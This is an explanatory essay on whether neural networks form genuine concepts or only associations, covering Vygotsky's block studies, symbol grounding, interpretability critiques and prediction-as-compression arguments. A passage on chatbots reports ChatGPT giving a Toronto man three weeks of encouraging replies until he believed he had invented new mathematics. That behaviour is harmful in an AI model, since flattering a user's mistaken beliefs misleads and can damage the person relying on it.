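# Conceptual abstraction in neural networks: do models form concepts, or only associate words and images?

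## What it means to form a concept rather than an association

Conceptual abstraction means keeping what many cases share and dropping what varies between them. Someone with the concept of a dog can apply it to a poodle, a chalk drawing, the German word "Hund" and a breed they have never seen. An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights. Networks have learned to write essays and label photographs from text and pictures in which some things appear together far more often than others. Researchers disagree about whether the networks have formed concepts that hold across wording, pictures and languages, or have only linked "dog" to "bark", "leash" and a certain texture of fur. Such links are enough to pass many tests that seem to require the concept.

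Psychologists had a version of this argument about children in the 1920s. They ran into the difficulty that two quite different ways of grouping things can produce identical answers, and anyone testing a language model faces it too.

### How the networks learn

A large language model predicts how a text continues. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The usual notation, as in Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models*, is $P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$: the probability of token $w_n$ given all the tokens before it. Training compares this forecast with the token that really came next. The standard measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the average over the training text of

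$$-\log P(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1}).$$

The loss at each point depends only on the probability the model gave the true next token, with no term for meaning. Using natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

Between the input and the forecast lie layers of neurons. A neuron is a single unit in the network whose numerical response varies with the input. The pattern of numbers across many neurons that stands for an input, or for part of it, is a representation. Since a representation is a list of numbers, it is also a direction in a space of many dimensions, and researchers commonly compare two of them, $u$ and $v$, by the angle between them:

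$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Image-text models use cosine similarity in the training itself. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Its developers collected 400 million pictures from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it, as they explain in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One network turns the picture into a representation, another does the same for the text, and both representations live in the same space. Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. Within a batch the algorithm raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. For picture $i$, with $s_{ij}$ as its similarity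 to text $j$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply differences in similarity count. A matching term runs the other way, from each text to all the pictures, and the total is the average of the two. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each one contained about a billion false pairings to push apart.

CLIP and language models both start from co-occurrence. CLIP's only training signal is which picture came with which text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) traces the connection between language models and co-occurrence. Older methods counted how often words appear near each other and newer ones predict words, but both draw on the same statistics. Next-token prediction differs mainly in pairing whole contexts, rather than single words, with the word that follows.

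Two words can end up with similar representations without ever appearing together, if they appear in similar contexts, so a network that learns from co-occurrence can learn more than a list of word pairs. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) demonstrates this in an artificial language of 48 token types, which fall into groups of synonyms. The network trained on 500,000 examples of a context and its next token, with no information about the groups, yet the distances between its token representations tracked how differently the tokens behaved in context. Real text has more structure. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that words co-occur less the further apart they are in WordNet, a database that organizes English words into categories and subcategories. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry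 of model representations* (2026) found that the arrangement of representations survived substantial changes to the co-occurrence statistics, because many words jointly determine it.

So a network that starts from co-occurrence can end up with something better organised than links between paired items. Whether it has concepts depends on how one defines "concept".

### Association, relation, concept

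An association is a learned link between two items that tend to occur together, with no record of how they are related. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) uses the example of salt and pepper. Thinking of one brings the other to mind, and each joint appearance strengthens the link. On the strictest version of the theory, only a contrasting association can break such a link, and reasoning cannot.

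A relation is a specific way in which two things are connected, such as "is kept in" or "is part of", and it can hold between many different pairs. A sword is kept in a scabbard, and an arrow is kept in a quiver. "Sword" and "shield" may be just as strongly associated as "sword" and "scabbard", but neither object is kept in the other. Many relations also have a direction. A wheel is part of a car, but not the reverse. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so a high cosine between "wheel" and "car" cannot by itself show which is part of which.

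A concept is a learned grouping or rule that applies to new cases whatever their surface form, and is distinct from the things that often appear with its instances. For example, photographs of cows usually contain grass, but a learner with the concept of a cow recognises a cow on a beach and does not mistake an empty meadow for a cow.

Most uses of concepts also require binding, or keeping track of which property or role belongs to which thing. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so someone who knows only which words occurred cannot tell who bit whom. A picture of a red cube next to a blue sphere raises the same problem, because each colour has to be matched to its shape. In early trials for CLIP, a system that predicted only which words a caption contained, ignoring their order, learned to recognise the categories of a standard image test three times as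 fast as one that predicted the caption word by word. This hints that naming the objects in pictures needs very little binding. The finished CLIP does take in word order, but it is trained only to score the right caption above the others in the batch, and presumably few of those contain the same words in a different order.

A neural network's architecture doesn't settle whether it forms concepts or only associations. Its weights are links that change with experience, which sounds like association by definition. But *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* points out that these links run between units much smaller than a concept, and that a pattern spread across many of them could support either plain associations between concepts or more systematic combinations. Answering the question requires looking at both the network's behavior and the internal processing that produces it.

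### Vygotsky's blocks

Chapter 5 of *Thinking and Speech* (1934), by the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, describes the experiment that best shows the difference between forming a concept and forming an association. His colleague Leonid Sakharov largely developed the method and presented it in 1928, the year he died. It was published in 1930 as Sakharov's *On the methods of investigating concepts*. More than 300 children, adolescents and adults took part in the studies.

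The experimenter sets out wooden blocks that differ in colour, shape and size, each with a nonsense word on its underside, then turns one over and asks the subject to pick out all the others with the same word. After each attempt the experimenter reveals one more block, and the subject tries again. The modern set has 22 blocks in five colours and six shapes, and its four words (*lag*, *bik*, *mur* and *cev*) stand for the four combinations of tall or flat with large or small. Colour and shape are irrelevant, although people notice them first. The words are nonsense so that subjects can't rely on meanings they already know.

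Suppose the sample is a yellow triangle. A child adds several blocks with corners, notices that one of them is blue, and goes on to add blue blocks, including circles and semicircles. After a while the child starts choosing blocks because they are round. The last block may have nothing in common with the yellow triangle. The child had a reason for each choice, but no single reason covers the whole group. Vygotsky called the result a chain complex. The process behind it is associative chaining, which means passing from one item to the next by whichever link is strongest. He found the same pattern in early speech. One child said "kva" for a duck on a pond, then for any liquid, including milk, then for a coin with an eagle on it, and finally for round things that resembled coins.

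Children move from association towards relation as they grow. Vygotsky described this as a progression from heaps, through five kinds of complex, to the concept.

| Grouping | What holds it together | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Heap | The child's passing impression, or blocks lying near each other | An arbitrary handful |
| Associative complex | Any likeness to the sample, a different one each time | Some yellow blocks, some triangles |
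| Collection | Things that complete one another | One block of each colour; cup, saucer and spoon |
| Chain complex | Each item's likeness to the one before | Corners, then blue, then round |
| Diffuse complex | A likeness so vague that it has no limit | Triangle, trapezoid, square, hexagon, circle |
| Pseudoconcept | Visible likeness that happens to pick out the right members | All the triangles, because they look alike |
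| Concept | A rule abstracted from the cases | All the triangles, because each meets the definition |

A complex links blocks by properties they really have, which a heap does not. Any property can serve as a link and none has priority, which distinguishes a complex from a concept. Vygotsky compared a complex to a surname, since a person is a Smith through some actual tie to the family rather than any general feature. He also thought that complexes alone never turn into concepts, and that the child has to learn separately to single out one feature and hold on to it. He believed that words make this possible by giving the child a way to direct attention.

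Adults group things in complexes as well. Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, retells a story from the research of Vygotsky's circle, in which an experimenter showed an illiterate peasant a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log. Told that somebody had called the first three alike, the man answered that the log belonged with them too. When the experimenter said that those three were tools, the man agreed, but replied that without wood one could not build anything. His answer is sensible and states a relation, since tools are for working on wood, but he still grouped the four things by the practice that connects them rather than by the category "tool". Wallis believes that language models work in this older way, completing familiar practices without referring to things.

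Vygotsky went further, concluding that no accumulation of associations ever amounts to a concept. He was arguing against the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who held that a more powerful intellect simply has more connections of the ordinary kind. Both positions also appear in the current debate about scale in AI. But Vygotsky's evidence came from children and adolescents sorting blocks, and it cannot show what happens in a network with billions of connections.

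### Why a pseudoconcept is hard to catch

The pseudoconcept is the stage that matters most for testing machines. A child asked to match a yellow triangle picks out every triangular block on the board, just as an adult with the idea of a triangle would. According to Vygotsky, the child goes by how the blocks look, but an observer couldn't tell this from the chosen blocks alone. He compared the pseudoconcept to a whale, which looks like a fish but has a different origin.

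The difference is even harder to see in everyday speech than with the blocks. Adults set the boundaries of children's word meanings by calling dogs "dog" and other animals something else. The child's grouping then matches the adult's concept, however the child arrived at it, and the two understand each other. Vygotsky had to use nonsense words to remove this guidance. A language model gets far more of it, because it learns from text written by people who already have the concepts. A model that relied only on similarity of context would still group most things correctly, so familiar material is a poor test of whether a model has formed concepts.

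A person's response to correction can reveal a pseudoconcept when the sorting alone cannot. In *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing and Other Vygotskian Constructs*, Towsey and Macdonald (2009) repeated the block experiment in Johannesburg with 60 people aged 3 to 76. The experimenter turns over one of the chosen blocks to show that it has a different word on it. A participant who was following a rule concludes that shape was not the answer and clears away the whole group. A participant who was going by likeness removes only that block and insists that the rest still belong together because they are all the same shape. Participants also matched the four words to four glasses and then to four candles, which tests whether they can apply the words' meanings to objects other than the blocks. Thinking became more conceptual with age, most steeply between the 11-year-olds and the 15-year-olds. Each age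 group had only ten people, so the exact timing is uncertain.

Blunden (2009), in *When is a concept really a concept?*, doubts that passing the correction test with the blocks shows a true concept. He notes that the test comes from E. Hanfmann and J. Kasanin, who studied the blocks in 1942, and not from Vygotsky. He also thinks a participant can pass it by picking out visible features and using them consistently, which takes intelligence but falls short of a concept in Vygotsky's sense. For Blunden, a true concept is part of the shared activities of a community. No list of visible features leads to a concept of a moon that covers both the moon of romantic evenings and Ganymede, which orbits Jupiter.

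In 1972, the philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related complaint, which Mikhailov recounts and partly accepts in *L. S. Vygotsky* (2023). The block task treats a concept as a combination of properties that one can see or feel. The concept "tableware" does not fit this description, because something is tableware because of its use for eating, and we perceive that use no more directly than we perceive that something is tableware.

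Both objections seem right about the blocks. "Tall and small" is a thin concept, and mastering it shows little about how anyone comes to understand tableware, let alone justice. But the problem of the pseudoconcept remains, because the wrong process can produce right answers whichever theory of concepts is correct.

### Five marks of a concept

There is no agreed test for having a concept, in people or in machines. This report uses five criteria, which none of these authors proposes as a set. They should not be stricter than people can meet. Vygotsky thought that adults, too, often think in pseudoconcepts, so a model's occasional failure is weak evidence that it lacks a concept.

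1. It holds across surface forms. The grouping should survive a change of wording, of language, or from word to picture. This is the easiest mark for associations to imitate. Some neurons in CLIP respond to a thing's picture and its written name alike, but CLIP's training paired pictures with words to begin with.

2. It extends to new cases where co-occurrence misleads. Novelty alone is not enough, because a new photograph of a cow in a field still has the field in it. The case has to set the usual company against the rule, as the cow on the beach does.

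3. It keeps instances apart from mere associates. A leash goes with dogs and is not a dog. The log goes with the saw and is not a tool, and a learner with the concept can say so while still knowing that the two belong to the same job.

4. The learner can state the rule, and the statement fits the use. The second half matters more. Vygotsky distrusted definitions because a child who gives one may only be reproducing what adults have said, and a model whose training text includes dictionaries invites the same suspicion. The statement therefore has to predict how the learner treats new cases. A missing statement is weaker evidence than a false one: adolescents in his experiments often applied a concept correctly and then, when he asked for a definition, merely listed the blocks. Language models can meet this mark in at least some settings. In the four experiments of *LLMs model how humans induce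 logically structured rules* (2025), they put logical rules into words, applied them and revised them to fit the evidence.

5. The internal state that carries it affects behaviour. A researcher may find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the input concerns bridges, and the network may make no use of it. The remedy is a causal intervention: change the state and see whether behaviour changes as predicted. When researchers artificially strengthened a state for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude, Anthropic's language model, Claude applied the bridge's name to its own physical form. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) connects this misuse with an older requirement from philosophy, that a concept must allow for correct and incorrect application. On one view, training gives an internal state the function of representing a particular thing, and switching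 it on for anything else then counts as an error. An association can drive behaviour as well, of course, so the intervention has to alter how the network sorts cases, and not merely make it mention bridges more often.

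## The case that models only link words and images

Sceptics about neural networks make two claims that are easy to confuse. The strong claim is that a network does no abstraction and only stores and follows links between items that occurred together. The weaker claim is that a network does abstract, but the result falls short of a human concept because it has no parts to recombine or no connection to the things it is about. The strong claim already looks doubtful, because the small network that learned the synonym groups of an artificial language kept what several words shared and dropped the rest. The best sceptical arguments mostly support the weaker claim, even when sceptics use them to argue for the strong one.

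### Links between things that have no parts

The oldest of these arguments dates from 1988, when connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind using networks of simple connected units, was becoming popular. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn begin by observing that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity, meaning that the ability to think one thing brings with it the ability to think related things.

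They explain it by comparing two machines that both infer "A" from "A and B". The first, which they call classical, writes expressions on a tape and follows the rule that whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. Because the rule applies to any expression of that form, it covers cases that nobody prepared for. Given "(A or B or C) and (D or E or F)", the machine writes "A or B or C". The second machine is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" excites another node labelled "A". The inference is correct, but the first node doesn't contain the second in the way that the expression "A&B" contains "A". The labels only help us read the network, which would run exactly as before if someone swapped them. To infer "C" from "C&D", the network needs another pair of nodes and another link.

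A mind built like the second machine could easily be able to think that John loves the girl but unable to think that the girl loves John. People aren't like that, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that, at the level of thought, the human mind is not a network of this kind. If a language model has only links, it should grasp such rearrangements well where its training text covered both versions and poorly elsewhere.

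Fodor and Pylyshyn had already argued that spreading a representation over many neurons, as modern networks do over thousands, doesn't guarantee that it has parts in their sense. The parts must mean something themselves, as "John" does in "John loves the girl".

A better reply starts from Fodor and Pylyshyn's own concession that a network can implement a classical machine, so that its larger patterns behave as structured expressions. *Systematicity redux* describes the resulting dilemma for connectionists. Either their networks fail to explain systematicity, or they explain it by implementing a classical machine and so offer no alternative to it. The second outcome would undermine connectionism as a rival theory of the mind, but it would support the view that models have concepts, since such a network would have what Fodor and Pylyshyn say thought requires. Their argument therefore depends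 on the premise that a network's states are related only as cause and effect, never as part and whole. That was true of the hand-drawn and hand-labelled diagram in their example, but it may not be true of a trained network, and researchers can look for symbolic structure in its vectors.

### Words without a world

Fodor and Pylyshyn at least grant that a network's states represent things. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a model could not learn meaning from text alone. They defined meaning as the relation between the forms of a language (its marks or sounds) and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns, and eventually takes the place of one of them. It manages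 small talk, but when the other person reports a bear attack and asks what to do with a couple of sticks, it has no useful advice because it has never come across a bear or a stick. In a 2021 paper, Bender and three co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" for a system that strings forms together according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning.

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, gives the argument a more exact form. He treats a language as a mapping $L$ from a set of concepts $K$ to a set of words $W$, with one word per concept. People's use of the language produces a table of probabilities,

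$$P_{ij} = \Pr(w_i \mid c_j),$$

the chance of word $w_i$ in context $c_j$. A language model learns $P$, but never sees $K$ or $L$. Now suppose that a community on another planet has a set of concepts $K'$, none of which we share. It could happen to have as many concepts as we do, and to talk about them with the same probabilities. Since the choice of sounds is a convention, its words could be the same as ours too. Then

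$$K \cap K' = \emptyset, \qquad W = W', \qquad P \approx P'.$$

A model trained on our text would be the same as one trained on the aliens' text, so nothing in the model would determine whether a given word referred to our concept or theirs.

Nissani concludes that language models cannot understand anything they produce, but his argument seems to show less than that. For the two tables to match across every context, the two worlds would presumably have to correspond piece by piece. If dogs chase cats in our world, the counterparts of dogs in the other world would have to stand in a matching relation to the counterparts of cats. A model that captured this shared pattern would have dropped everything that differs between the worlds, which is an extreme case of abstraction, though it could not determine which world its text described. Nissani admits that he leaves out synonyms and words with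 several meanings, but his argument depends more on the assumption that having a concept means being tied to one definite thing. Anyone who accepts that assumption should deny concepts to any model trained only on text. But if a concept is a rule that extends to new cases, one can accept the whole thought experiment and still ask whether the model has learned the rule.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad called the missing tie the symbol grounding problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, but they already had a first language and knew a good deal about the world. Harnad adds in a note that all of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. Learning from that literature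 alone would be close to how text-only models train.

A sceptic can argue that training a network on pictures does not take it beyond association, because a picture is only a grid of numbers to the network. On this view, captioned pictures just add more co-occurrence, such as that between the word "cow" and certain pixels.

Harnad's own remedy is the best reply to this. He proposed that a system should start from copies of the shapes that objects cast on the eye. A neural network would receive these copies paired with names and learn which features reliably distinguish horses from things that might be confused with them. Unlike the word "horse", which is arbitrary, the shape of a horse's image depends on the horse. Once "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, a person who has never seen a zebra can recognise one from the description "horse with stripes".

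CLIP's training is close enough to Harnad's method that "only more co-occurrence" is an incomplete account of it. But a sceptic can still object to which features the network extracts. A network trained in Harnad's way keeps whatever features separate the alternatives it has met so far. If all its cows stood on grass and none of its horses did, grass is enough to tell them apart. Harnad also thought that grounded names amount to an "inert taxonomy" until the system can combine them into propositions, so solving the grounding problem would still leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's problem unsolved.

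### Completing a practice

In support of his view that language models complete practices, Wallis distinguishes Type 1 thinking, which recalls what came next last time, from Type 2 thinking, which represents things and makes plans about them. Suppose an ambulance passes one window and you look towards the next. You may be reasoning that objects continue to exist and have to go somewhere. Or a flashing light at the first window has always preceded one at the second, and you need no more than that. Wallis explains chess-playing language models in the same way. A model that continues the string "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6" may be completing the performance of a good game, with no idea of a piece that persists from move to move. (He takes the two knights in that string for the same piece. They are White's and Black's, which rather supports his point that the tokens alone don't tell you.)

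Wallis (2026), in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language*, distinguishes between detecting a thing and recognising it. A telescope wired to a light sensor could turn on a lamp whenever the Evening Star appeared. The lamp would not mean "Venus", because the device has no model of a world with planets in it. Wallis also adapts a scene from Wittgenstein, in which a child fetches bricks for a builder. After enough towers, the child picks up a pyramid once the builder has called for three blocks. The builder assumes the child shares the plan to build a tower, but the child may only have learned the sequence. Adults misread pseudoconcepts in much the same way. The peasant who put the log with the saw was forming what Vygotsky called a collection.

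All of this shows that completing remembered sequences *could* produce the behaviour. To conclude that it did, Wallis must also assume that whenever completion is enough to explain a performance, completion produced it. In all his examples, the past is a good guide. If the ambulance stops between the windows, someone who believes in lasting objects will expect to find it there, while someone following the correlation will know only that the second light failed to appear. Chess games also tend to reach positions not found in any recorded game within a few dozen moves, after which there is no old game left to complete.

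Wallis's account of grounding also contains a tension. He holds that language models escape the grounding problem because their tokens stand for activities internal to the system, yet he suggests that a model recommends glue on pizza because it has never tasted glue. If a model's only activity is producing text, it is hard to see how that activity could ground a word like "glue". On his view, a model that correctly separated the log from the tools could also just be performing the practice of answering quiz questions, so the theory is testable only if Wallis specifies in advance which answers completion cannot produce.

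Wallis expects models to fail where they lack a "cognitive tool", meaning a taught procedure such as the one for adding very large numbers. He also thinks models could be taught to think in terms of things, so his is the weaker of the two sceptical claims.

### Labels mistaken for contents

Researchers who look inside networks often report finding concepts there. Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht (2026), in *Reify This*, call this reification, or treating an abstraction as a tangible thing. They compare it to early intelligence research, where psychologists used factor analysis to condense many correlated test scores into a few factors, then treated the main factor as a thing in the head that causes the scores. But factor analysis will produce factors from any data, including a mixture of oak trees, boat speeds and cat whiskers.

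Weatherby and colleagues see the sparse autoencoder as the modern counterpart. It is a network trained to describe another network's internal activity as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature in Claude responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to its name in several languages. Claude wrote labels for the features based on the texts that activated them most. Weatherby and colleagues object that for every clean example there are hundreds or thousands of senseless ones. In a later experiment by other researchers, "Homer takes us on an epic journey" came under the label "numeric values and related words".

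Other work supports the worry. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates by eye from the graph that the Golden Gate label fits only the strongest of that feature's activations, fewer than a tenth of the total. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Those networks have learned nothing, so the explanations cannot be describing their concepts. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.

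Even a genuine feature may be a collection of associations. Near the Golden Gate feature, Anthropic found features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo*, which are all associated with the bridge but are not bridges themselves. The features near one for "inner conflict", such as those for conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22", look more like instances of a common idea.

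Defenders can reply that researchers do more than label features. When researchers turned up the bridge feature, Claude's description of itself changed, whereas nobody can make boats go faster by turning up the common factor of oak trees and boat speeds. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what single neurons contribute to a model's output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

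Interventions can also mislead. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a network's internal state to change its behaviour in a particular way. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when applied at four different strengths. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the vector is the concept. Hewitt still accepts that models learn high-level concepts, which is consistent with his finding, since a flawed description of a network's contents tells us little about the contents themselves. It is also unclear how many researchers simply equate vectors with concepts. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* makes related criticisms but suggests that most individuals probably have a more nuanced position.

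The essay also describes chatbots as chaining one association to the next. For example, a Toronto man, Allan Brooks, told ChatGPT that pi seemed like "a 2D approach to a 4D world". Over three weeks of encouraging replies, he came to believe that he had invented a new field of mathematics. Each reply was close to the one before. Weatherby and colleagues contrast this with science, where experiments and instruments limit what the next idea can be.

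Sceptics cannot simply combine these arguments. Harnad thought networks could help solve a problem with symbols, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that networks lacked symbols. According to *Computation and its Connotations*, Weatherby holds that linguistic meaning comes mainly from differences between signs, so he has no reason to accept that a model needs contact with the world before its words can mean anything.

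### What tests should show

If the strong claim is right and a model only follows associations, it should never reliably beat the association baseline, which is the score from always picking the most strongly associated answer. It should do well when that answer is correct and fail when it is wrong. Given an invented word, it should have only the surrounding words to go on.

The weaker claim is compatible with a model beating the baseline, and the gaps it predicts depend on why someone doubts that models form concepts. Harnad expected ungrounded systems to perform well for a while and then make glaring mistakes that no person would, such as failing to grasp that a phone still exists after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Nissani's argument makes no prediction, because he would deny that a model understood even if it answered every question perfectly.

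| Reason for doubt | What tests should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| No parts to recombine (Fodor and Pylyshyn) | Success with one arrangement of a thought, failure with its rearrangement | Equal success with both, including arrangements absent from the training text |
| No contact with things (Harnad) | Howlers about ordinary objects | Recognising a zebra from "horse with stripes", with no zebras in the training data |
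| Practices in place of things (Wallis) | Success along familiar sequences, failure when they break off | Keeping track of an object through events with no close precedent |
| Labels mistaken for contents (Weatherby and colleagues) | Labels that fit only the strongest examples, and equally good ones for untrained networks | Labels that predict how the network treats new cases and fail on untrained networks |

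Familiar material is a poor test, so the results are most informative when a baseline that uses only association scores low and the training data contain nothing close to the answer.

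## The case that learning to predict produces concepts

People who think that networks form concepts usually agree with sceptics that training begins with links between things that occur together. But they think that a network that learns enough links, and has to use them on new material, will come to rely on whatever the links have in common, and that it then has a rule. If they are right, Vygotsky was wrong to think that associations never add up to a concept.

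### From one ball to all solid things

In *The emergence of abstract ideas*, Colunga and Smith (2003) hold that abstraction is just generalization. We extend what we learn about particular things to similar things, and need no separate faculty for abstraction. Their evidence comes from children's first nouns. Given a carrot, a tomato and a rabbit, a young child may well put the carrot with the rabbit. But if an adult calls the carrot "a dax" and asks for another dax, the child picks the tomato. Two-year-olds, unlike younger children, also extend a new name for a solid object to things of the same shape, and a new name for a substance such as face cream to things of the same material.

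Colunga and Smith explain the change in three steps. A child first links the word "ball" to particular balls and "cup" to particular cups. The child then learns from these links that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. Finally, the child learns from such generalizations that solid things are named by their shape.

To check whether association alone could produce the third step, they trained a small network that adjusted its connections according to which units were active together. Some units stood for words and others for an object's shape, material and solidity, with a hidden layer in between. The vocabulary had the same patterns as the first 300 nouns that English-speaking children typically learn, including exceptions such as "bubble", which names something non-solid by its shape. Each time "ball" appeared in training, the shape was the same and the material was random.

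Colunga and Smith then gave the network shapes and materials that were not in its training. The hidden layer represented solid things similarly if they had the same shape, and non-solid things similarly if they had the same material. A second test relied on the fact that early nouns almost never cover both solid and non-solid things ("egg" is the one exception). A learner who generalizes from these nouns shouldn't extend the name of a solid object to the same shape made of shaving cream. The network didn't, and children aged 30 to 36 months didn't favour the shaving-cream match either.

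The network had separate units for solidity, so it didn't have to discover that property. But it learned that shape matters for solids and material for non-solids without being given that rule in training. The rule applies to words and objects that have never occurred together, which is inconsistent with the strong sceptical claim.

### How an image network drops what varies

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has described how something similar could happen with pictures. He starts from John Locke's puzzle that the general idea of a triangle has to fit triangles of every size and angle, yet no single image could have all those properties. Buckner thinks that deep convolutional networks, the design behind the big advances in image recognition in the 2010s, solve this by "transformational abstraction". They reduce the effect of nuisance variation, meaning differences in position, size or angle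 that change the pixels without changing what the object is.

1. A filter compares each small patch of the image with a pattern, such as a vertical edge.
2. A threshold turns negative results into zeros.
3. A pooling unit takes the results from several neighbouring positions and passes on only the largest.
4. The next layer applies its own filters to the pooled results, so that edges combine into angles, angles into shapes and shapes into objects.

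For a filter $w$ and patches $x_i$ in a neighbourhood $R$, the first three steps amount to

$$y = \max_{i \in R}\,\max(0,\; w \cdot x_i).$$

If an edge produces 0.9 at one position and 0.1 at the others, the output is 0.9. If the edge moves to the next position within the neighbourhood, the output is still 0.9, so it shows that an edge is present but not exactly where. After many layers, a chair seen from the front and a chair seen from behind can have similar representations despite having few pixels in common. Buckner therefore treats abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given set of tasks, one representation is more abstract than another if it tolerates more of the variation that is irrelevant to those tasks.

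The objection that theories like this are circular goes back to the philosopher Edmund Husserl. Things resemble one another in endless ways, so a learner who groups triangles by likeness must already know which likeness counts. In Buckner's networks, the training labels determine this. But people chose the labels, and engineers chose pooling because they knew exact position rarely matters. Labels also can't stop a network from relying on grass to recognise cows if every photograph labelled "cow" contains grass.

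Buckner left open whether such networks could learn the most abstract concepts, such as number, without extra components. His later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, is more ambitious. He argues there that suitably designed networks can explain a wide range of human and animal abilities, according to the commentary *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025).

### Predicting very well

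Language models learn without category labels, so any pressure to form concepts has to come from prediction itself. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics and helped develop the methods behind these models, argues that prediction is enough, because a system has to understand what a text is about in order to predict the next word very well.

Hinton traces the idea to a tiny language model he built in 1985. The abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* (University of Bristol) presents the model as a way to unite two theories of meaning, one that a word's meaning is a set of features and another that it is the word's relations to other words. The model turned each word into features and let the features interact to predict those of the next word, learning both steps from its errors. It stored no sentences but could correctly complete some it had never seen. Hinton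 told R&D World that large models are more than autocomplete because they too predict from features of words. An excerpt from Robert Wright's *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) points out that nobody gives these models a dictionary, yet they end training with a system for representing what words mean.

Suppose a model has to complete this story: "Anna left her keys in a drawer and went out. Ben moved them to a coat pocket. Anna came back and looked for them in the…" A model that tracks who saw what will predict "drawer", while one that follows the most recent link between the keys and a place will predict "pocket".

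But words like this are rare. Suppose they make up one in a thousand, and understanding raises the probability the model gives the right word from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on those words then falls by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.002. A model can therefore get quite good at prediction without the understanding that the example of Anna's keys requires. Hinton's argument works only for a model that already predicts so well that few easier improvements remain.

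The statistician Andrew Gelman raises a different problem in *I disagree with Geoff Hinton regarding "glorified autocomplete"* (2023). He says he often does a kind of autocomplete in research meetings. Somebody describes a problem, it reminds him of another one, and he talks about that. This is often useful, but he finds it quite different from stopping to reason something through. He suspects that Hinton, being more consistently logical, doesn't recognise the difference. A reader's comment under the post questions the premise that understanding is the *only* way to predict well, which is the weak point of Hinton's argument. Hinton gives a good reason to think that understanding would lower the loss, but he still needs a reason to expect training to find it rather than an enormous collection of shortcuts.

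### Why a rule costs less than a list

The usual reason is compression. If a model gives the next token a probability of $P$, an efficient code based on its forecasts needs about $-\log_2 P$ bits to record that token. Apart from the choice of units, this is the same quantity as the training loss, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. The full cost of recording a text this way includes the model:

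$$\text{total length} = L(\text{model}) + L(\text{text} \mid \text{model}).$$

A list of links between words can improve prediction only by getting longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion ordered triples, and three words are still a very short piece of text. Giving each word 300 features takes only 15 million numbers, and whatever the network learns about one word then carries over to others with the same features. A list for Colunga and Smith's 300 nouns would have to record separately for each noun whether it names things by shape or by material. A rule can be stated once, with a few exceptions, and also covers new nouns.

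Ordinary training penalises a model's prediction errors but not its complexity. Models are pushed to find rules because there is far more text than their weights could store as a list. But the simplest rule may not be the concept. "Look for grass" is a short rule for recognising cows, and compression favours the concept of a cow only once the training data contain enough cows on beaches and enough empty meadows that the shortcut causes too many errors.

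### Meaning as a position among other meanings

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that a compressed account of text is only about text. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the sceptic has assumed, without showing it, that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. We can imagine postage stamps made of glass, stamps bigger than a house, or pheromone stamps used by intelligent ants. Nobody considered all of these while learning the term "postage stamp", so the objects it refers to can't be what fixed its meaning. These stamps share the role of something you pay for and attach to a letter to have the letter delivered.

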